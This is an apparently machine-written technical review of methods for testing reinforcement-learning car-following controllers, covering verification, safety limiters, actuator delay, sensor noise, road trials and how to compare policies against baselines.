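| Proof | What the leader does | What the follower can do | Time covered |
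|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH-COMP benchmark | Slows at about 2 m/s² from 32 m/s | Decides every 0.1 s, with a lag of about 0.5 s in its acceleration | 5 s |
| Teuber and colleagues | Holds its speed | Brakes at B immediately, decides at least every T seconds | Unlimited |
| Prebet and colleagues | Accelerates or brakes in any way up to fixed limits | Always achieves a minimum braking rate, decides at least every T seconds | Unlimited |

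Prebet and colleagues checked two networks trained by reinforcement learning in a highway simulator and found many unsafe decisions. They attribute some of these to differences between the simulator and its written specification. A network cannot learn to respect a specified limit on braking or reaction time if its training simulator handles that limit differently.

Hart and colleagues' policy would probably fail this kind of check as well. At the edge of the envelope, the only permitted action is to brake fully at once, but the policy's reward favours building up the braking over about a second. An envelope for this policy would have to include the build-up, so it would require larger gaps.

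Checks of single decisions are becoming routine for small networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes a contest between tools for such checks, which included a new cruise-control benchmark with 50 properties. The best tool gave an answer for every property, proving 34 and refuting 16. Two other tools refuted 17, so at least one property has both a proof and a counterexample, perhaps because the result depends on rounding. Because tools can disagree in this way, a safety claim is worth checking with a second one.

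A proof of this kind applies to one set of network weights, so every update to the policy requires a new verification, as Krasowski (2024) points out in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists other difficulties, including large networks, properties that the tools cannot express, and building a correct and useful model of the learning environment. Car following with one leader avoids much of this because it involves few variables, but adding lane changes would bring the difficulties back.

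### Limiting the policy while it drives

A program can check the present state at each time step and block unsafe accelerations, rather than checking every possible state in advance. Krasowski calls this online verification. It gives a firmer assurance than a penalty in the reward, which discourages collisions but does not prevent them. Yan, Cui and colleagues note in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) that policies trained with penalties can still violate safety limits, especially early in training or in unfamiliar traffic. Their system uses a safe distance to choose which of up to 11 learned networks may act.

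For car following, ElSamadisy, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Reinforcement-Learning-Based Car-Following for AVs*, introduced a controller called SECRM with a built-in safety limit. SECRM-2D, by Shi and colleagues, adds lane changes. It turns the safe-gap formula around to find the highest speed the follower may have at the next step:

$$v_{\max} = -\frac{rb}{2}+\sqrt{\left(\frac{rb}{2}\right)^2+2b\left(g-g_{\min}+\frac{v_l^2}{2b_l}-\frac{rv}{2}\right)}$$

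The follower's acceleration may not exceed (v_max − v)/r, where v is its current speed, v_max is the highest speed allowed at the current gap, and r is the reaction time, equal to one time step of 0.1 s. If both cars drive at 15 m/s and can brake at 9 m/s², with a margin of 2 m, then v_max at a gap of 3 m is 14.7 m/s. The follower must therefore brake at 2.9 m/s² or harder. At 24.5 m, the target gap of Hart and colleagues, v_max is 24.4 m/s and the limit has no effect.

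The full crash rates from Shi and colleagues' tests on the loop road and the motorway model also cover two conventional formulas, the IDM and the Gipps formula:

| Controller | Loop, normal traffic | Loop, heavy traffic | Loop, emergency braking | Motorway, emergency braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECRM-2D | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Earlier learned policy | 3% | 7% | 21% | 24% |
| IDM | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
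| Gipps formula | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12% |

SECRM-2D did much better than the learned policy, but on the loop road two conventional formulas did just as well as SECRM-2D. Shi and colleagues do not give the number of runs behind these percentages. If there were 100 runs per scenario, an observed collision rate of 0 per cent would put the upper bound on the true rate at 3 per cent. The case for SECRM-2D therefore depends more on the derivation of its limit than on the tests.

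The Gipps result is puzzling because a car using this formula behind a leader drives at exactly the highest speed the same safety rule permits, so it should not crash into the car ahead either. Lane changing may explain this, because the baselines used the simulator's own rules for lane changes needed to follow a route. Whatever the reason, the result shows that the formula for the highest safe speed does not by itself guarantee that a car will avoid crashes.

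The guarantee also depends on correct estimates of reaction times and braking rates. Suppose both cars drive at 15 m/s with a gap of 3.5 m, the smallest that these settings allow. If worn tyres reduce the follower's braking from 9 to 6 m/s² and the leader brakes at 9 m/s², the follower hits the leader at a closing speed of 4.6 m/s (17 km/h). At a gap of 24.5 m, the same error would not cause a collision. SECRM-2D is particularly vulnerable to such errors because its reward encourages it to drive as close to the limit as comfort allows.

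Cautious assumptions reduce this risk but also lower speed somewhat. In a test with dense traffic, raising the assumed reaction time for the controlled car and the vehicles behind it from 0.1 to 1 s lowered the average speed from 21.3 to 19.2 m/s. Neither setting led to a crash.

A cut-in can also break the guarantee. If another car moves in too close, the calculated limit may require more braking than the car can deliver. The limiter then applies full braking, which is the best available response but may not prevent a collision.

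### Testing the policy and the limiter separately

A combined system with no collisions may consist of a good policy and a limiter that rarely acts, or of a bad policy that the limiter constantly rescues. Three sets of runs on the same scenarios distinguish them:

1. The policy drives without the limiter, and the tester records collisions and required decelerations as usual.
2. The limiter works with a deliberately bad policy, for example one that always requests full acceleration. Any avoidable collision is then a fault in the limiter or in its assumptions.
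3. Both run together, and the tester records how often the limiter changes the acceleration, and by how much.

The first set needs careful interpretation for SECRM-2D, because its limiter rescales the network's output instead of clipping it, so that the highest output always corresponds to the highest permitted acceleration. Without the limiter, the same output can mean a different acceleration, and the network may never have learned to use it. For such a design, a more useful figure is the share of time steps in which the limit is below the car's normal maximum acceleration.

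Frequent interventions are a problem even if they prevent every crash, because a limiter acts late. If a follower holds 15 m/s, 24.5 m behind a leader that brakes at 9 m/s², the limiter with the settings above does nothing for 1.4 s and then applies full braking. The car stops in time, but the jolt is severe and the driver behind has less room to stop. A policy that brakes early avoids both problems.

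A policy that is smooth and string stable on its own may lose both properties when a limiter keeps overriding it. The comfort and traffic-flow tests therefore have to include the limiter if it will be active on the road.

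## From the simulated car to a real one

Most of the tests so far use a simulated car that reaches the commanded acceleration immediately and knows the gap and speeds exactly. In a real car, a lower-level controller adjusts the throttle and brakes until the acceleration roughly matches the command, which takes time. The car's response also depends on the engine, the slope, the load and the tyres, and the sensor that measures the gap makes errors. Hart and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed an instant response and that real response times matter, particularly when speeding up. They left this to a later paper.

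### Delay and lag

A simple model describes the car's response with two numbers. The delay φ is the time before anything happens, and the time constant τ sets how gradually the acceleration then approaches the command. If u is the commanded acceleration and a the actual one,

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \frac{u(t-\varphi)-a}{\tau}$$

Once the delay has passed, the car reaches 63 per cent of a new command after τ and 95 per cent after 3τ. Together, the two effects add about v(φ + τ) − bτ²/2 to the stopping distance when the car brakes at a commanded rate b. With a delay of 0.2 s and a time constant of 0.5 s, this is roughly 10 m at 15 m/s. In the full-braking example, a follower that waits 0.83 s would then have to brake at 8.6 m/s² instead of 5 m/s² to stop 2 m behind the leader. This estimate is pessimistic because brakes usually respond faster than engines.

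In *Longitudinal Dynamic versus Kinematic Models for Car-Following Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, McPhee and Azad (2019) trained a policy on a simulated car that responded instantly, then tested it on simulated cars with these delays. They used the same algorithm as Hart and colleagues. The leader drove at a constant 30 m/s, and the follower started at 27.5 m/s, 2.5 m further back than intended.

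| Simulated car | What the policy trained on an instant response did |
|---|---|
| Instant response | Came close to the best possible solution |
| 0.2 s delay | Did slightly worse, but the gap error returned to nearly zero |
| Time constant of 0.5 s | Took longer to settle |
| Both | Never settled: the gap error swung between −0.22 and 0.73 m |

An error of under a metre is harmless at this speed. But the oscillation arose even though the leader held a constant speed, and any vehicles behind would have to respond to it. Testing the delay and the lag separately would not have revealed the oscillation.

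This happens because the policy corrects an error again before its earlier corrections have taken effect. With a delay of 0.2 s and time steps of 0.1 s, two commands are always pending. Lin and colleagues added the pending commands and the car's actual acceleration to the policy's inputs and retrained it with both effects in the simulation. The retrained policy again came close to the best possible solution, but it needed twice as many neurons per layer and 1.5 million training steps instead of 1 million. The comparison is a little rough because the program that calculated the best solution used a coarse grid and ended up about 0.5 m off target.

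The policy of Hart and colleagues already observes the car's acceleration, but in training this always equalled the last command, so the network could not learn what a difference between the two means. The policy also has no information about pending commands. A version for a real car would therefore need retraining, and probably extra inputs.

Evidence from real vehicles supports modelling the actuators in training. In *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025), a policy trained with an actuator model began its steering corrections earlier and was significantly faster in the real world than one trained without it. If the actuator delay is uncertain, the designer can vary it at random during training. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) reports that this makes policies more robust.

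A tester can also add delays to an existing simulation. *SWIFT* (2026) adds delays of 100, 500 and 1,000 ms to a simulation of a complete self-driving system, and finds only a modest loss of performance at 100 ms. In that set-up, the system makes its next decision only when the previous command takes effect, so a longer delay also means fewer decisions. A car-following test should vary the delay and the decision rate separately.

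### How real cars carry out a command

The right values for the simulation have to come from measurements. In *Experimental study and modeling of the lower-level controller of automated vehicle*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) used two converted Changan cars. The lead car drove a preset speed profile, and the following car used a simple formula to command accelerations in proportion to the gap error. They recorded commanded and actual accelerations in 21 runs, then used ten runs to fit three models of the car's response and the other eleven to check the models.

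The fitted delays and time constants were between 0.78 and 1.08 s, considerably longer than Lin and colleagues had assumed. The car also did not fully reach the acceleration the formula commanded. In one model, a steady command of 2 m/s² produces only about 1.5 m/s².

Such delays can make a line of vehicles unstable. The linear controller from the earlier example, which has a time gap of 2 s, damps every disturbance if the car responds instantly. With a pure delay of 1 s, however, speed swings with a period of about 6 s grow by about 60 per cent from one vehicle to the next.

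In the experiment, the two better response models fitted almost equally well but implied very different minimum time gaps for stable traffic. Their typical acceleration errors were 0.30 and 0.35 m/s² on the runs kept for checking. The first model implies that traffic is stable only with time gaps of at least 3.5 s, which corresponds to a flow of 964 vehicles per hour, while the second allows gaps of 1.9 s, or 1,688 vehicles per hour.

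The 3.5 s figure is doubtful as a prediction. Under a steady command, the model behind it delivers only 36 per cent of the commanded acceleration, compared with 73 per cent for the other model. The models therefore differ most in their response to slow changes, and runs with constantly changing speed provide little evidence about that response. Before relying on either figure, a tester should also measure how the car responds to hard braking and to commands held for several seconds.

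### Slope, load and grip

A 5 per cent uphill slope reduces a car's acceleration by about 0.5 m/s², and a heavy load reduces the acceleration that a given engine force produces. Alves Neto and Mozelli (2022), in *Robust Longitudinal Control for Vehicular Autonomous Platoons Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated nine followers with masses up to 300 kg above or below the assumed values and with uncertain engine response. A conventional learned policy had a lasting spacing error under these conditions, and also on a 10-degree slope, which reduces acceleration by 1.7 m/s².

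The alternative policy outputs a change in acceleration, and a program adds up these changes over time to produce the command. The command keeps adjusting as long as an error remains, and in these simulations the error returned to zero. The tests did not include emergency braking, where the accumulated command must also reverse quickly.

Feedback of this kind cannot make up for missing grip. A policy that learned to rely on braking at 9 m/s² may start braking too late on a road where the tyres can deliver only 5 m/s². The designer can vary the grip during training. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) does this for a car-following task, and also varies mass, air drag and engine properties. A policy trained this way still needs either an estimate of the current grip or enough caution for the worst case.

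### Noisy and missing measurements

Even small measurement errors can make a ride uncomfortable. Suppose a controller adds 0.5 m/s² of acceleration for each 1 m/s of speed difference, and the measured difference has a random error of 0.2 m/s at every 0.1 s step. The error alone causes a typical jerk of 1.4 m/s³, even when the car ahead holds a constant speed. Smoothing the measurements reduces the jerk but delays the response to real braking.

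*Adaptive Cruise Control Utilizing Noisy Multi-Leader Measurements* (Ni, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) studies a learned ACC that also responds to the vehicle ahead of the leader. Radar can sometimes detect that vehicle because the waves pass underneath the leader, but the measurements are likely to be less accurate. One network computes an acceleration for following the leader, another computes one for following the vehicle ahead of it, and the car applies the lower of the two. Both networks have a memory, so they can average out some of the measurement noise.

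In the test, the first vehicle in a line of 20 slowed from 33 to 21 m/s and then recovered. The simulation included a sensor delay and an actuator lag of 0.2 s each. Measurements of the immediate leader had random errors of 0.2 m and 0.2 m/s. For the second vehicle ahead, Ni and colleagues tried errors from 0.5 m and 0.5 m/s up to 2 m and 2 m/s, with 20 runs at each level.

At the lowest noise level, the speed drop shrank from 12 m/s for the first vehicle to about 9.3 m/s for the last, which was clearly better than the system that used only the immediate leader. At the highest noise level, this advantage almost disappeared. Networks without memory produced far more large jerks.

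The limit at 2 m/s is plausible because, at that noise level, the difference between two successive readings has a typical error of 2.8 m/s, about three times the speed a fully braking leader loses in one step. But each policy in the study trained with the same noise level it faced in the test. The errors were also independent from step to step, which makes them easy to average out. A real radar with distance readings that stay 1 m too long for several seconds would be harder to handle, so a test should also include lasting errors.

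Ni and colleagues deliberately left out lost detections, which could be more dangerous than noise. When the policy of Hart and colleagues has no leader, its gap input is 200 m, so a brief sensor failure would look like an open road. Suppose both cars are driving at 12 m/s with a gap of 20 m, and the sensor loses the leader for one second just as it brakes at 9 m/s². If the follower accelerates at 2 m/s² for that second, it must then brake at 6.5 m/s² to avoid a collision, compared with 2.6 m/s² without the failure. The software around the policy should therefore retain the last known leader in the input for a short time, and the tester should remove the leader from the sensor data for 0.1 to 1 s at the worst moments.

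### From a vehicle model to the road

Testing then moves from cheap and safe to expensive and realistic:

| Stage | What it adds | What should send the policy back |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed vehicle model | Delay, lag, slope, load and tyres | A collision that an ideal driver of the same car could avoid, a lasting oscillation, or a wrong time gap |
| Hardware in the loop | The car's control computer and data connections, with a simulated car and traffic | Late commands, or behaviour that the measured delays do not explain |
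| Test track | Real brakes, tyres and sensors in repeatable scenarios | Delays or stopping distances outside the range covered in simulation |
| Public road with a driver | Traffic, weather and sensor problems that nobody planned | An intervention needed to prevent a collision, or repeated unexplained braking |

A failure on the track may come from an error in the vehicle model rather than a bad policy. In that case, the tester has to correct the model and repeat the simulated emergencies before retraining the policy.

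On a track, a real car can drive alone while an on-board computer simulates the leader and other vehicles, so a policy that fails the full-braking test damages nothing. *Energy-Efficient Driving in Connected Corridors via Minimum Principle Control* (2022) used this method to test a conventional fuel-saving controller. Slope and weather changed fuel economy by 2 to 3 per cent depending on the direction of travel, so the researchers drove every test in both directions. A simulated leader does not test the radar, so some runs need a soft target that the radar can detect.

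Some designs separate the learned policy from the real car's dynamics entirely. In *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a real vehicle tracks a virtual one, which can pause for several time steps if the real vehicle falls behind. This helps in normal driving, but if a real leader brakes hard, the car following it has no time for such a pause.

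Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Data-Driven Control Framework Using Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, report three of the four stages for one system that uses separate networks for speed and steering. They trained and tested it in CarSim, a detailed vehicle simulator, then with a real control unit in the loop, and finally in a Toyota Corolla Cross on an expressway in ordinary traffic.

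| Stage | Time headway | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| CarSim | About 0.9 s | Above 2 s |
| Hardware in the loop | About 1 s | Above 10 s |
| Expressway | About 0.9 s | "Consistently safe", with no figure |

The similar headways suggest the speed policy transferred well to the real car. The hardware stage was useful because it revealed steering jitter caused by delays and limited precision in the data connection. On the road, actuator delay caused small steering oscillations.

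But the policy should not have passed the first stage. Its reward is highest at a headway of 1.5 s, yet it settled at 0.9 s, which Huang and colleagues call stable and safe without explaining the difference. They also describe a time to collision of 3 s as dangerously low for the conventional controller they compare it with, but present values above 2 s as a strength of their own policy.

None of the reported stages includes an emergency stop. In CarSim, the leader braked at no more than 1.5 m/s². If both cars can brake equally hard from the same speed, a follower with a headway of 0.9 s, measured between bumpers, has at most 0.9 s for sensing, computing and building up its braking. The response times in the Changan experiment would take up nearly all of that time or exceed it. The road test shows that the system can follow ordinary traffic, but Huang and colleagues don't report the distance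 driven or how many times the driver had to intervene.

### One hundred cars near Nashville

As of 2023, the largest field test of automated vehicles for smoothing traffic took place on Interstate 24 near Nashville from 14 to 18 November 2022. CIRCLES, a consortium of American universities, worked with Nissan and the Tennessee transport department and used 100 Nissan Rogues (Brook-Jones, 2022, *CIRCLES consortium conducts artificial intelligence test to reduce vehicle traffic*). CIRCLES aimed to dampen stop-and-go waves and save fuel for all vehicles on the road, including those not in the test.

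*Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that the team tested both mathematically designed controllers and ones developed with AI. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé et al., 2024) describes two learned types, one that chooses an acceleration directly and one that works through adaptive cruise control. Both control only speed, and neither communicates with other cars.

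A central server also sent the cars information about traffic further ahead. The server's speed planner, which was not part of the learned policy, used average speeds for road segments of 500 to 800 m. These data were about three minutes old, and a car at 15 m/s covers 2.7 km in that time, so a policy that relied on them without also tracking the car in front would be dangerous.

For training, Jang and colleagues simulated one learned car behind a leader that replayed speeds recorded on the same motorway. Twenty-four simulated human drivers followed the learned car, each using the IDM with random noise added to provoke traffic waves. The evaluation used eight such groups in a row. This setup tests the effect on other traffic far more directly than a line of identical learned cars would, because only one vehicle in 25 is automated.

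On the road, a human driver supervised each car. In the ACC-based type, the network's commands also passed through the cruise control before reaching the brakes. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) gives more detail for a Toyota RAV4 that ran a non-learned controller the same week. The controller could act only while the driver had cruise control switched on, and certain events disengaged it automatically. If this happened in slow traffic, the driver carried out the controller's commands manually, with help from a researcher in the passenger seat. These stretches need separate analysis because the driver's reactions replace the car's.

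Nearly 300 cameras along the motorway recorded the trajectories of the test cars and the surrounding traffic, so researchers could measure whether a wave shrank behind a test car, which the car's own sensors cannot show. The RAV4 locally dissipated a stop-and-go wave in heavy traffic. This supports the idea that a single car can smooth traffic, but it is not evidence for the learned controllers. The energy savings of at least 10 per cent given in Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES* are the project's goal, not a measured result.

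Even a week without a crash would be weak evidence of safety. A comparison with the US average for police-reported crashes requires 1.6 million crash-free miles, so each of the 100 cars would have had to drive 3,200 miles every morning.

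## Reaching a verdict: baselines, trade-offs and published practice

A developer has to decide whether to use the policy, or which of two policies to use, from dozens of test results in different units. Converting every result to a score and adding up the scores fails when one of the results is a count of collisions.

### Safety as a gate

Suppose two policies each drive 1,000 test runs. The tester scores safety as the percentage of runs without a collision, and rates comfort and efficiency from 0 to 100.

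| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a collision | 5 | 0 |
| Safety score | 99.5 | 100 |
| Comfort score | 90 | 80 |
| Efficiency score | 90 | 85 |
| Total if safety counts for half | 94.75 | 91.25 |
| Total if safety counts for nine tenths | 98.55 | 98.25 |

Policy A scores higher both times, although it crashes in one run out of 200. Policy B scores higher only if safety makes up more than about 94 per cent of the total weight. If policy A crashed once instead of five times, that threshold would be almost 99 per cent. Collisions are rare even for a bad policy, so they have little effect on an average.

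Before the tests, the tester sets conditions that every policy has to meet, such as having no collision in any run where an ideal follower would avoid one. The tester rejects any policy that fails, however smoothly it drives, and compares the rest on comfort and efficiency. If one policy is better than the others on both, the tester chooses it. If none is, the tester should publish both sets of results and leave the choice to whoever will use the car.

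The gate's requirements can determine whether an advantage matters. The version of Hart and colleagues' policy with a 1 s time gap allows a third more traffic than the default version, but if the gate includes the minimum following distance in UN Regulation 157, that version fails and its higher flow is irrelevant.

*Implicit Action Chunking for Smooth Continuous Control* (2026) compares several learning methods on emergency braking, checking first for collisions. None of the methods had one, so they were then compared on jerk. The proposed method had a root-mean-square jerk of 47.9, compared with 90.3 for the best of the others. If the unit is m/s³, however, even 47.9 is far beyond any comfort limit. Policies that pass the safety gate therefore need to be compared with absolute comfort limits as well as with each other.

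Training can include a constraint similar to a gate. *Adaptive Autopilot* (Selvaraj, Vitale and colleagues, 2024) rewarded policies for driving like aggressive, normal or conservative humans, with the constraint that headway stay above 1 s. The constraint's weight grows during training while the policy violates it and shrinks once the policy complies. The normal and conservative policies rarely came near the limit, and differed from the predicted human acceleration by only 0.04 and 0.01 m/s² respectively. The aggressive policy had to depart further from human driving to meet the constraint, and differed by 0.28 m/s². A policy trained this way still has to pass the gate in testing, because the constraint only limits an average, and the aggressive policy sometimes dropped below 1 s before it braked.

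### Why the training reward cannot be the judge

The total reward, which training maximised, is also a weighted score. When Hart and colleagues ran their policy and a calibrated IDM behind the same Naples leader, the policy scored about 6,860 points. The IDM scored about 6,730, or 98 per cent of the policy's total, without any training on the reward.

The lead of 130 points is also no evidence of safety. The safety term subtracts at most one point per time step, so the policy loses at most 10 points in the last second before a crash. It could have gone through a dozen such seconds and still had the higher score.

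### Human drivers, the IDM and predictive control

A jerk of 0.6 m/s³ or a headway of 1.2 s is easier to interpret when compared with another driver's result behind the same leader. Recorded human drivers are the easiest baseline to obtain, because a dataset of leaders usually includes the people who followed them. They are also a lenient baseline, because a simulated policy receives the exact gap and responds immediately, while the human had a reaction time and the recording adds measurement noise.

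The IDM runs in the same simulation as the policy, so it is a fairer baseline, but at equal settings it keeps larger gaps. To match the policy's gap, the tester has to lower the IDM's time gap from 1.5 to 1.1 s behind a leader at 12 m/s, and to about 0.7 s behind one at 14 m/s. Because no single setting matches the policy at every speed, the tester should first compare the two at equal settings to see how they differ in use. The tester should then adjust the IDM's time gap until the average gaps over the whole test agree, and repeat the comparison to see which drives better at the same average gap.

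Model predictive control (MPC) is the most demanding of the three baselines. At every time step, the controller predicts the motion of both cars over a short horizon and searches for the sequence of accelerations with the lowest cost. It applies only the first acceleration, then repeats the search. It needs no training, and its designer can impose limits on gap and acceleration directly. If MPC minimises the same cost that the policy's reward expresses, the difference in performance shows how far the trained policy falls short.

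Predictive control can be a hard baseline for a learned policy to beat. *Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026) compares controllers that steer a car along 30 unfamiliar tracks. Neither predictive control nor the learned policy failed on any track, but the typical error was 0.16 m for predictive control and 0.26 m for the policy.

### The velocity-control study of Zhu and colleagues

Zhu and colleagues compared a learned policy with human drivers and with predictive control. The preprint and the 2020 journal article of their study describe different policies, but both use the same 1,341 car-following events from the I-80 highway, 938 for training and 403 for testing.

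In the preprint, Zhu and colleagues' policy kept headways of 1 to 2 s, while the human drivers' headways ranged from 0 to 6 s. The minimum time to collision (TTC) fell below 5 s in 8 per cent of events with the policy and 35 per cent with the human drivers. Part of this difference is to be expected, because the policy's reward penalised every TTC below 7 s.

For the journal version, Zhu and colleagues lowered that threshold to 4 s. They had tried values from 1 to 9 s and found little effect on the driving, which suggests that low TTCs were rare in this traffic whatever the reward. They also added the comparison with predictive control:

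| | Learned policy | Predictive control | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average headway | 1.24 s | 1.23 s | 1.61 s |
| Average jerk | 0.63 m/s³ | 0.70 m/s³ | 1.73 m/s³ |
| Computing time for 403 events | 20.7 s | 5,305.9 s | – |

The policy also had fewer TTCs below 10 s than the predictive controller. Zhu and colleagues call it "only slightly better" overall, and even this small lead depends on how they set up the predictive controller. They gave the controller a target headway of 1.2 s to match the policy, which is fair. But the controller's horizon was only 1 s, too short to take account of a collision two seconds away. Its cost function also penalised jerk lightly, treating a jerk of 6 m/s³ the same as a gap error of 1.5 m. A higher weight on jerk might have reversed the 10 per cent difference in comfort.

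The policy's clear advantage is that it needs only about 1/256 of the predictive controller's computing time. However, the predictive controller also kept up with real time on the researchers' computer, since it needed 13.2 s per event on average and every event lasted more than 15 s. The margin is larger on more recent hardware. In *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study with scale-model racing cars, a decision took 0.2 ms with the learned policy and 13.2 ms with predictive control. Both are fast enough for a car that decides every 0.1 s.

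The policy had no collisions, but it relied on an override. In the journal version, the override commands braking at 3 m/s² whenever the gap falls below the safe gap, calculated for a reaction time of 1 s, both cars braking at 3 m/s² and no margin at standstill. Without the override, the policy had 447 collisions in 3,000 training episodes. The override was also active in the tests, and its threshold is close to normal driving. For example, at 12 m/s and a headway of 1.24 s, it takes over as soon as the follower closes in at more than 0.74 m/s. Zhu and colleagues do not report how often it took over. The low average jerk suggests that this did not happen often, since a change in acceleration of 3 m/s² in one time step is a jerk of 30 m/s³, and such jumps could make up at most 2 per cent of all steps.

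The override assumes that the leader brakes no harder than the follower. If both cars drive at 15 m/s with a headway of 1.24 s and the leader brakes at 9 m/s², a follower limited to 3 m/s² hits the leader at 6.2 m/s (22 km/h), even if it reacts at once. The study supports the claim that, in ordinary motorway traffic, the policy followed more closely than the human drivers, with less jerk, and performed about as well as a simple predictive controller. The policy would fail a safety test that includes full braking by the leader.

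### Choosing the final network on the test data

Another weakness of the preprint is that its test events were not an independent test. Zhu and colleagues trained the network for 60 passes through all the training events and kept the version with the highest average reward on the test events.

Every measured score contains some luck. If 60 versions are equally good and their scores vary independently, the highest-scoring one will on average appear 2.3 standard deviations better than it is. The effect in the preprint is probably smaller because successive versions of one network resemble each other. Zhu and colleagues also found similar rewards on the training and test data.

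Rare failures are the greater concern. Suppose each version would crash once in 403 events on average. Each then has a 37 per cent chance of completing the test without a crash, and several of the 60 versions would almost certainly do so. The preprint's reward falls without limit as the TTC approaches zero, so choosing the highest reward tends to pick a version that avoided a crash by luck.

The remedy is to divide the events into three sets: one for training, one for choosing the final network, and one for testing that nobody uses until the choice is final. Constructed scenarios need the same separation, so a developer who picks the best of ten networks on the braking grid needs different speeds and gaps for the final test. The journal version does not mention using test data for selection.

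### Training more than once

A program generates random numbers from a starting number called the seed. These numbers determine a network's initial weights, the noise in its trial actions and, often, the order of the training leaders. Hart and colleagues' training was unstable, so another seed could give a much worse policy. They show one example training curve for each network and report no results from repeated training.

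*Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) used three to ten seeds in a driving simulator and warns that on another task, repetitions with identical settings "can diverge substantially".

The number of trained networks to test depends on the claim. To approve one particular network for a car, the tester needs to test only that network. A claim that a reward function or training method produces safe policies requires testing several networks, because one success may be luck. If all five of five training seeds produce a policy that passes, the 95 per cent upper bound on the share of seeds that fail is still 45 per cent. With ten out of ten, it is 26 per cent.

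The results should appear separately for each seed. If four policies never crash and the fifth crashes in 10 per cent of runs, the average collision rate is 2 per cent, which is not the actual rate for any of the five.

Repeated testing cannot replace repeated training, although both use random seeds. A study of robot control, *Cross-Platform Learnable Fuzzy Gain-Scheduled Proportional-Integral-Derivative Controller Tuning via Physics-Constrained Meta-Learning* (2025), trained with one fixed seed and used 100 others to vary the test conditions. Its 10,000 test episodes are a thorough test of one trained controller, but they do not show whether a second training run would have worked. When repeated training is impractical, a study should at least report that it was not done. *Auto-JEPA* (2026), which uses a much larger driving network, states that its scores come from one selected version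 and are not averages over retrained models.

### A policy for traffic lights

In *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections*, Kumar, Mishra and colleagues (2025) combined recorded and constructed tests. They trained two policies to follow other cars and obey traffic lights. One used DDPG, the algorithm Hart and colleagues used, and the other used soft actor-critic (SAC), which encourages more varied trial actions. Both policies learn to treat a red light as a stopped car of zero length at the stop line.

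Training used 95 lead vehicles that drones recorded in Athens and 200 random ones. Neither policy had a collision in tests behind 63 other recorded leaders, and neither ran a red light in 128 simulated signal scenarios.

In a further run, the leader braked to a standstill twice, first at 6 m/s² and later at 5 m/s², while the follower could brake at no more than 4 m/s². Both policies stopped about 2 m behind the leader. This test is milder than the researchers' description of it as an extreme situation suggests. The speed changes they list imply that the leader was driving at 12.5 m/s before the first stop. A follower at the intended gap of 20.75 m needs to brake at only 2.5 m/s² if it reacts at once, and at about 4 m/s² if it reacts after one second. The run therefore shows that the policies react within roughly a second.

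This design also includes an override, with an even more cautious threshold than the one Zhu and colleagues used. If the override was active in this run, it would have triggered full braking about 0.1 s after the leader began to slow, and the stop would provide little evidence about the networks. Kumar and colleagues describe smooth, slightly delayed braking, which suggests that the override was inactive.

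The comfort results need correcting. The study gives an average jerk of 0.63 m/s³ for the DDPG policy, but states that its jerk was below the comfort limit of 1.5 m/s³ only 9.52 per cent of the time. These cannot both be true, because jerk above 1.5 m/s³ for the other 90 per cent would give an average of at least 1.36. The study's percentages, 9.52 for DDPG, 30.16 for SAC and 31.75 for human drivers, equal 6, 19 and 20 out of 63, the number of test drives, so they are probably the shares of drives in which jerk exceeded the limit. That would fit the study's conclusion that the DDPG policy was the most comfortable.

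The reward would be a poor measure of that comfort. Its jerk penalty grows with the fourth root of jerk, so doubling the jerk raises the penalty by only 19 per cent. Going from steady speed to braking at 4 m/s² in a single step of 0.04 s incurs a jerk penalty of 1.8 points. If the same braking builds up evenly over one second, the penalty adds up to 20 points, eleven times as much, because each of the 25 steps is penalised separately.

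### Which checks are common and which are rare

The table compares nine studies of learned car-following policies. "Yes" means the study reports a relevant test, "partly" means the test is incomplete or milder than those described in earlier sections, and a dash means no result is known. For jerk, "yes" means the study applies a limit, and "partly" means it only reports values.

| Study | Full braking | Unseen leaders | Jerk limit | Desired speed | Line of vehicles | Vehicle dynamics | Several seeds | Real vehicle |
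|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, 2019, human-like policy | – | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2020 | – | Yes | Partly | – | – | – | Partly | – |
| Hart and colleagues, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | – | – | – |
| Shi and colleagues, 2022 | – | Yes | Partly | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Liu and colleagues, 2024 | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | – |
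| Selvaraj and colleagues, 2024 | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Kumar and colleagues, 2025 | Partly | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Huang and colleagues, 2025 | – | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Kumar and colleagues, 2026 | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | – | – |

All nine studies test with unfamiliar leaders, and most measure jerk. Only Hart and colleagues have the leader brake at the physical limit, and only Huang and colleagues use a real car. No study in the table combines full braking with a realistic vehicle response, as a real emergency would. Few of the studies repeat the training. The journal article by Zhu and colleagues shows the average and spread of several training runs, but does not give the number of runs or the spread of the test results.

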